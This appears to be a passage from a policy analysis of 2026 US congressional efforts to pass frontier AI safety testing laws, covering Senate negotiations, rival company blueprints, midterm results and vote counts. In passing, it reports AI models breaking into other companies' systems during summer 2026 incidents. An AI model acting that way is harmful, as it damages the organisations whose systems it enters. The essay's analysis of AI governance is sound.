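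Coxon's resignation seems to have prompted Congress to act more quickly than the hacks had, even though it harmed nobody and so was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Solender counts several new bipartisan efforts in the following week. Part of the reason may be that Congress had been away in August. Another is that insiders who warn about their own company's product are hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology.

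The resignation may also have made the issue easier to reject. The hacks were documented events that a bill could address with rules on containment and reporting, while Coxon's warning about human extinction was a prediction. President Trump could call that prediction a hoax, but he could hardly have said the same of a break-in that OpenAI had admitted.

### What the senators were negotiating

On September 9, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post by Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer. He wrote that the window was open "for now". He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned and to accept an imperfect law. The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

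Thune was working with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text, so what is known comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. According to Rozen's article and an earlier one, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators were discussing four main elements:

- a "duty of care", under which developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and, if the commerce secretary asked, prove that they had taken reasonable precautions
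- government auditors, whom the secretary could send to test a company's products
- a power to block the release of models the government considered unsafe, which companies could challenge in federal court
- preemption of state laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon

The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The power to block a model went further than SB 1047, which left the decision to release with the developer unless the state went to court. As described, though, a model could go on sale if officials did nothing, so release did not require their approval.

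It was still striking that a Republican majority leader discussed the blocking power. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The senators disagreed most about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the talks but had influence over them. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the bill more narrowly, as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description leaves out hacking and loss of control,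 the dangers that the summer's incidents had demonstrated.

By September 11, Gold (2026) was predicting in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill would face difficulties, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year.

### The refusals and the stall

On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the idea of a law. AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. But the reported Senate proposal contained no moratorium, and Thune had said the day before that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the race.

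Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has great power over AI companies. The June export order against Anthropic had shown that it does have this power, but a law could add a published standard and a way to appeal.

Other Republicans showed little urgency. John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no solution ready for a vote, and senators told Roll Call that their weekly lunch had not covered AI regulation in depth. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Louisiana's John Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. He planned to propose a bill for a kill switch that companies would control themselves, and to ask for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once if no senator objects.

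On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so any markup "would have to be during a lame duck". Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

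### Which of Kingdon's streams was missing?

The problem stream was in place, since members of both parties had called for more oversight and could cite recent incidents. The policy stream was less ready than it looked. Congress had several bills, but none had enough support to advance, and the one the majority leader favored had no public text. Kingdon writes that a window can close because no single alternative emerges.

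The politics stream was the main thing missing. The Speaker had signaled that he would not act before the election, and Trump suggested that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules.

Cruz blamed the stall on disagreement between the parties, not on the White House. But the White House probably contributed to that disagreement, because senators who expect a veto have little reason to annoy their allies by compromising. Democrats' demands for stronger tests might have sunk the bill under any president, though presidents can do a lot to settle such disputes. In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress amendments to strengthen Kefauver's drug bill within weeks of the news about thalidomide.

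### Five ways a window can close

The version about the calendar is the easiest to check. Lehane and the reporters covering Congress both make it, and its premise is that unfinished bills expire in January 2027. In September the House had one week of sessions left before the election and the Senate three. All this is true, but sponsors can introduce the same text again in the new Congress. They lose time and perhaps some colleagues. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, is a Republican who publicly disagreed with Trump's "hoax" remark, and he is retiring. (Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, so his vote for a strong bill was not certain either.)

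OpenAI and Anthropic worry more that AI will outgrow the institutions meant to govern it. Lehane writes of a "closing window to establish durable safeguards" before that happens. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei fears that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. There is good evidence that AI is advancing faster than governments can respond. OpenAI reports that its agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Governments make rules much more slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

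However, this argument is about when a law will still be useful, not when one can pass. More powerful models make testing harder and more urgent, but so far they have also made politicians more willing to act. Amodei himself writes that Claude Mythos Preview proved beyond doubt that AI models have strategic importance, and that policymakers are now "unusually open" to action. A testing law could therefore be easier to pass in 2028 than in 2026 but provide much less protection.

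Amodei's essay also contains a version of the closing-window claim that concerns public attention. The opening he describes depends partly on a public backlash against unregulated AI, and Downs's theory predicts that such feelings fade once people learn what a solution costs. The mood in the Senate did change fast. Semafor reported momentum on September 10 and a window that was "essentially shut" on September 16. But interest returned after the election. Three House members published their outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and on December 2 they released the draft, which Hashim and colleagues count among the strongest AI bills yet.

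A fourth worry is that opponents of regulation get richer every year. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh similarly argued that ChatGPT's launch increased the largest technology companies' power over policy. The fall in share prices on September 14 also suggests that as more of the stock market depends on AI, slowing the technology costs voters more, regardless of lobbying. Trump has called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. But wealth has not made the companies uniformly hostile to rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but was asking for federal requirements two years later.

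Many campaign groups fear instead that a weak federal law would close the window by seeming to solve the problem. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government hold every developer's safety framework to minimum standards. The group's president had warned in June that a weak national law would become a ceiling. Cantwell likewise opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The fear rests on the premise that Congress rarely returns to a subject. The drug laws give this some support, since Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 24 years after the 1938 Act, but the 1962 law that added the requirement also built on that Act.

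The effect of a weak first federal law depends mostly on whether it preempts stricter state laws. If states can still go further, it does limited damage and may leave behind a useful testing office. If they can't, it could block better laws for years. Lehane's advice not to let "the perfect become the enemy of the good" is sound without preemption but risky with it, and OpenAI's own blueprint includes preemption.

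### Anthropic's eighteen months

The closing-window claim is old enough to check against events. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, urged governments to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" and said the window for "proactive risk prevention" was "closing fast". Anthropic did not predict that laws would be impossible after eighteen months, though people could easily read the paper that way.

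The period ended in April 2026. By then California required large developers to publish safety plans, roughly the first thing Anthropic had asked for, and New York had passed a similar law that would start in 2027. Anthropic had also wanted someone to check whether the companies' statements were true, but no American law required this. The EU's testing duties applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety, and Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duty.

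The deadline turned out to be wrong as a claim about politics. Illinois's legislature voted for yearly audits in May, a month after the period ended, and in June Amodei wrote about a "unique window of opportunity".

The claim of a closing window holds up much better as a claim about prevention. The 2024 post recalled a warning from about 2023 that models might pose real dangers in hacking and weapons within two or three years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, just as the eighteen months ran out. By the summer, models were breaking into other companies' systems, so any American law on AI and hacking will now come after the first incidents.

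The post also predicted that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The export order against Anthropic itself somewhat resembled such regulation, and Congress had given officials no better tool.

### Objections to hurrying

A new opening has followed every alarm. Mythos Preview led to the White House order, the Hugging Face hack came just before two House bills, and the warnings of September revived the Senate talks. Skeptics can argue that missing one opening matters little when they are this frequent, but none of these has produced a federal testing law. Their argument also relies on incidents to keep bringing Congress back, and a later one could be far worse than a break-in at a software company.

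Another objection is that urgency favors whoever already has a draft. OpenAI published its blueprint in early June, within days of Trump's order and the Great American AI Act draft, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that lawmakers need the capacity to develop policy themselves, because just ratifying companies' proposals would not be democratic. That is right, but waiting would not necessarily help, because companies can keep drafting too. A deadline mainly helps companies if they have the only workable draft, and by autumn Congress also had texts that went further than OpenAI's.

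Hasty laws can also impose the wrong requirements. Amodei writes that when Anthropic's safety policy commits the company in advance to a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can revise its policy fairly easily, but a legislature may take years to amend a law, which is why Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

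Advocates of fast action can partly answer this by putting little detail in the statute. Congress could give government testers a right to examine models now, let an agency write and revise the test requirements, and have the law expire unless Congress renews it. But companies or a president can more easily influence an agency with broad discretion. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends public comment and a stated reason for each change to binding rules, which OpenAI's blueprint leaves out. Those steps take time, so a law may not be able to both adapt quickly and resist pressure well.

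### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) and Anthropic's framework appeared about a week apart. Both would require testing, but they differ on what happens to a model that performs badly in testing. The table draws on the blueprint's text as reproduced by the Institute for Security and Technology, Amodei's essay, and accounts of the framework in Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

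| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have models tested | Developers of the most capable models, with no figure given | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, if they have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development |
| Main dangers | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that improves itself | Hacking; biological weapons; loss of control; AI that speeds up AI research |
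| Who tests before release | CAISI | A government agency or authorized private bodies |
| After a bad result | The developer publishes the findings and its response, but may release the model | The government may block or reverse the release |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Fines tied to worldwide revenue, rising for repeat violations |

OpenAI's proposal also sets a deadline for testing. If CAISI lacks the staff or equipment to finish a test on time, the developer may release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the testers were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness until Congress amended the law in 1962.

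It is unclear how far OpenAI has moved since June. In September it called for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", but in his post Lehane still directs readers to the blueprint, under which CAISI cannot stop a release. He does want governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic's plan is stricter than OpenAI's, but the company admits that methods for evaluating models are still young and writes that it is "more confident about some parts of this framework than others" (Anthropic, 2026). Because the plan includes a power to block releases, it relies more on the tests, and unreliable tests would do more damage than under OpenAI's plan.

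Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. The company opposed SB 1047 and gave Britain's AISI one of its models only after releasing it, but it signed the EU's code.

Companies that publish open-weight models have more to fear from a release gate, because they cannot recall a published model. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code. OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights, and Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. In 2024, Anthropic held that rules should depend on measured risk and neither favor nor disfavor open weights.

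The two positions are closer than they sound, as long as open models lag behind closed ones. But according to AISI's measurements, the best open models are only months behind in hacking. A rule based on measured abilities would soon apply to them, and Congress would then have to decide whether to let a company publish the weights of a model that had failed a test.

### Do the leading firms want rules that only they can afford?

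Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that serve the industry they are meant to control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. Trump raised an incompatible objection, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

In its simple form, the charge that testing costs would crush small rivals is weak. Anthropic's plan would exempt any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. A company above either line can afford an audit. The spending test would also cover rich companies with few sales, which California's law mostly does not. OpenAI promises to spare startups too, but its blueprint sets no thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the blueprint's audits and evaluations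 could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to enter the top tier.

The timing doesn't fit the charge well either. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, a response to the June essay, Ojha notes that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* called for outside testing in March 2024. A critic could answer that later that year Anthropic told California that testing methods were too immature for officials to prescribe, so it supported testing in general while resisting a particular mandate. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws first because nobody yet knew how best to test for the risks.

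OpenAI has changed its position more. Lehane lists SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the company has supported, although Encode AI says OpenAI worked to weaken both. Lehane also admits that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the California bills it backed in September, and attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. That explanation may be sincere, but the bills were also fairly mild.

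The laws that pass tend to suit the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, finds that the strongest state proposals failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Lobbying is one explanation. Legislators may also prefer duties they know somebody can meet. Either way, a law that only requires leading companies to continue what they already do would burden them little and give them a national standard.

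A more serious danger is that companies would shape the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would write the methods for measuring how far AI has begun to improve itself, but it would work with developers and use measurements they supplied. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. A lenient benchmark would make even a strictly worded law lenient in practice, and few members of Congress could tell.

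Congress can't simply exclude the companies, because they employ most of the people who understand these models. The institute proposes that developers contribute, but that the methods be published, independent experts check them, and the public agency decide the final wording. It also thinks government employees could do the testing themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers. The White House, by contrast, is keeping its own benchmarks classified.

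## The 2026 midterm elections and the Congress of 2027

On November 3, 2026, five weeks after the Senate talks on AI stalled, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose the Speaker of the House and chair the committees. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, down from about 13. Polls show broad support for making AI companies meet safety standards. But President Trump can still veto a testing law, and few voters seem to have chosen a candidate because they wanted one.

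### What Americans tell pollsters

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults that Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, asked how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Ninety-one percent said it was very important (74 percent) or somewhat important (17 percent). But "guardrails" could mean tests of frontier models, protections for children or labels on fake videos. Someone who likes SB 53 and someone who wants government approval of every release would give the same answer.

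Another question came closer to a testing mandate. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Such a requirement goes further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which developers would only have to take part in tests. The question included a drawback but did not specify who would write the standards or whether a company could sell a model that failed them, which are the points legislators find hardest. As with the rival polls on SB 1047, opponents could probably get a much lower figure by describing a particular bill with its fines and new agency.

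*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on September 24–28 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China. Competition with China is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

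Both polls came out soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the other warnings of September, so they may have measured public concern at a peak. However, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll in March, before the summer's hacks, so that worry did not depend on the latest news. But the question was about daily life, and people who fear for their jobs may not care much about tests for bioweapons.

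### Did AI decide votes?

According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the Senate result to frustration with Trump. The AP-NORC poll also gives little reason to think AI policy moved many people from one party to the other. In that poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

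The best evidence that AI affected the midterms concerns data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over them with helping Democrats win. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That result comes from votes rather than polls, but voters can oppose a nearby data center without having a view on who should test AI models for hacking.

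Data centers could be an awkward basis for a testing law. When Newsweek rated every member of Congress from one (AI skeptic) to five (AI booster), the results mostly did not follow party lines. The clear exception was data centers, on which Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A sponsor who needs Republican votes would do well to keep a testing bill separate from data centers.

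### What the political committees bought

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

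Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. These are some of the contested races they entered, with figures from Sataua:

| Race | Spending | Result |
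|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th House district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |
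| Florida's 25th House district | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
| Montana's 1st House district | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7 to 51.5 percent |

The New York primary in June was the closest thing to a vote on testing, because Bores had co-written the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one in the race. Bores's defeat is therefore less of a warning to other legislators than it may seem.

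It is even harder to draw conclusions about AI from the November results. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, in a year when Republicans lost all over the country. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, which is hard to interpret as voters' judgment on safeguards. Other political money failed too, as *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"* (Gioino, 2026) describes. Graham's race is slightly more informative because her opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the industry's support by calling her "Data Center Darline", but nobody can tell how many of the 4.4 points between them came from that.

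A committee's overall success rate is no better evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. The committee won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losing candidates. The AI networks were also cautious. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future preferred safe seats, where a donation can win a member's goodwill but can't change the result.

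Members of the new Congress have less reason to fear Leading the Future's spending than Bores did. The group started in August 2025 with about $100 million, a sum meant partly to frighten legislators away from strict rules. It ended with just over $20 million and no clear victory in a close general election that it could credit to its views on AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

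Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, doubts that Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". He has a point about primaries, where the networks spent most of their money. A Republican from a safe district has little to fear from a Democrat but could lose to another Republican with $8 million of outside help. Sponsors of a testing law will need votes from such Republicans.

### Counting to 60 and 67

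Two House seats were still undecided on December 5, so the House figures are ranges. The Senate count for Democrats includes two independents who caucus with them.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats from January 2027 | 56 | 260 to 262 |
| Republicans | 44 | 173 to 175 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 60 to end a filibuster, then a simple majority | 218 |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 4 | None |
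| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed to override | 11 | 28 to 30 |

These minimums assume that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes. Each Democrat who defects means one more Republican vote is needed. Some Democrats will probably defect, since the party disagrees about preemption and pro-AI groups spent $11 million on Democratic candidates.

Persuading four Republican senators is realistic. Josh Hawley, who cosponsored a testing bill, could be one of them. But the Republicans most open to compromise are often those from competitive states, and some of them, including Susan Collins of Maine, lost their seats in the election. The remaining 44 may therefore be harder to persuade, on average, than the previous 53.

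Overriding a veto is much harder, because a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party. The Senate is the tighter constraint, so a bill that attracted ten Republican senators would pass easily but would not survive a veto from Trump. Democrats could change the Senate's rules to abolish the filibuster, but that would not help them override a veto. Trump's term also ends slightly after the new Congress does, so they can't wait for another president to sign the bill.

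In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) argues that Democrats have a reason to write a bill with light requirements because it has to survive a veto, a conclusion that suits opponents of strict rules. He is right about the bargaining position, since Trump can insist on changes that no majority of Congress wants. But Trump's leverage depends on his willingness to veto a bill that addresses something eight in ten adults consider very important, when 67 percent already disapprove of how he handles AI.

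### Who will handle the bills?

A new majority can do some things that a president cannot veto. Democrats will chair the committees starting in January. Maria Cantwell, who wants national laboratories to test frontier models, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been stuck since 2025. Committees could also subpoena the White House's unpublished testing framework or a company's internal test results, information that a transparency law would not give them.

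Members disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. Several committees now have a claim to the subject. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a single committee with members from both parties and both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946.

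That committee is a mixed precedent. Unlike most joint committees, it could write legislation, so Congress had one expert body on nuclear power. But it also promoted the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could similarly fall under the influence of AI companies, especially as its members would depend on them for technical knowledge. Select committees, which Congress sets up for a particular subject, often have no power to write bills. One on AI could hold useful hearings, but leaders might also use it to look busy while the existing committees kept control of the legislation. The chairs who would lose authority are likely to resist either kind of committee, and a fight over jurisdiction could take up months of a two-year Congress.

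A caucus is easier to form because it is only a group of members with a common interest. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Beyer is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act and Moran is a sponsor of the "kill switch" bill, so the caucus brings together members who might otherwise promote rival bills. It can't send a bill to the floor, but it could recruit Republicans, and overriding a veto would require at least 28 of them.

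### The defense bill

The annual defense authorization bill offers a way around some of these obstacles. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members often attach measures that could not pass alone. A president who objects to an attachment has to veto the whole bill, including military pay and weapons programs. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Both chambers overrode him, the House by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Many Republicans who would not defy him on a separate AI bill might again vote to override his veto of a defense bill.

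However, the defense bill's managers tend to drop anything that could cost it votes. In late 2025 Republican leaders considered using the bill to override state AI laws and gave up after members of both parties objected. A requirement that every frontier model pass safety tests before release would probably be dropped too. A narrower provision has better prospects, such as a duty to give the national laboratories access to models so that they can test whether the models could help someone build nuclear weapons. The bill already covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, so the subject would fit. The drawback is that a provision negotiated in private at the end of a very long bill may get little public scrutiny, and companies' lobbyists are good at following such negotiations.

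### The lame-duck session

By early December the lame-duck session had produced no testing law, only three new proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. In September some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson controls the House floor until January, so these Democrats have no more power to force a vote than they had in September.

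Democrats also have less reason to compromise in December than they did before the election. If they pass a weak bill that includes preemption to win Republican support, they give up the chance to write a better one a few weeks later. The main argument for accepting the weak bill is that the president may veto the better one.

### Trump after Shenzhen

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

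Trump's language has changed since September, when he dismissed calls for guardrails, but his position on a testing law may not have. A president can negotiate and abandon an understanding with Xi on his own, while a statute would bind him. Still, the meeting weakens his best argument against a law, because American rules would no longer give China an advantage if it accepts similar limits. Democrats could present a testing bill as the way to carry out what Trump says he has agreed to, which would let him claim credit for it.

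### What Amodei will press for

Amodei expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation" and says he will push for strong guardrails at both state and federal level, according to Newsweek. His support for state guardrails is important because OpenAI favors federal preemption of state laws. If the two leading companies disagree on this, supporters of preemption can no longer tell Democrats who want to keep state laws that the whole industry insists on a single standard.

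He would also accept a verifiable pause in developing advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, though he considers that unlikely. Without such a pause, he wants democracies to regulate strongly and slow their own companies while holding China back. To hold China back, they would control chip exports, improve security at AI laboratories, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

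This directly answers Trump's objection about China, but the lead it relies on may be small, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind closed ones at hacking. If export controls fail to widen that gap, there won't be much time for pacing. Testing takes less time than a pause, so a testing law doesn't depend on all of Amodei's plan. He also has an interest in export controls and rules against distillation, since both would protect Anthropic from competitors.

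### Closed, moved or widened?

The opportunity that Lehane and others described in September closed, or nearly closed, for the Congress then sitting, but the next Congress offers a better one. The Speaker who refused to act will lose his post, the committee that held up the main testing bill will have a new chair, and sponsors need nine fewer Republicans to end a filibuster. Legislators who missed the autumn deadline lost about four months. Anyone who had accepted a weak bill with broad preemption in September, expecting no better chance, would now regret it.

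Howlett's finding that most policy windows follow a regular schedule fits this case well. The date of the election was known in advance, and polls gave some indication of who might win. People who said the window was closing paid more attention to the end of one Congress than to the start of the next.

In the Congress of 2027, a duty to let government scientists test models could plausibly get 60 votes in the Senate and, attached to the defense bill, survive Trump's objections. A law that blocks a model's release until it passes safety tests is much less likely to pass, because it would need either his signature or 11 Republican senators willing to override his veto. That could change after another serious incident, or if Trump decides he wants to sign a bill.

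The prospects for a testing law could also get worse. Republicans may come to see testing as a Democratic cause. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Smith, and opponents will cite such losses whenever a bill advances, whatever caused them. The 2028 presidential campaign will begin in earnest during 2027, and after that neither party will be eager to give the other a success. Sponsors therefore have perhaps a year when the new majority can help them most.
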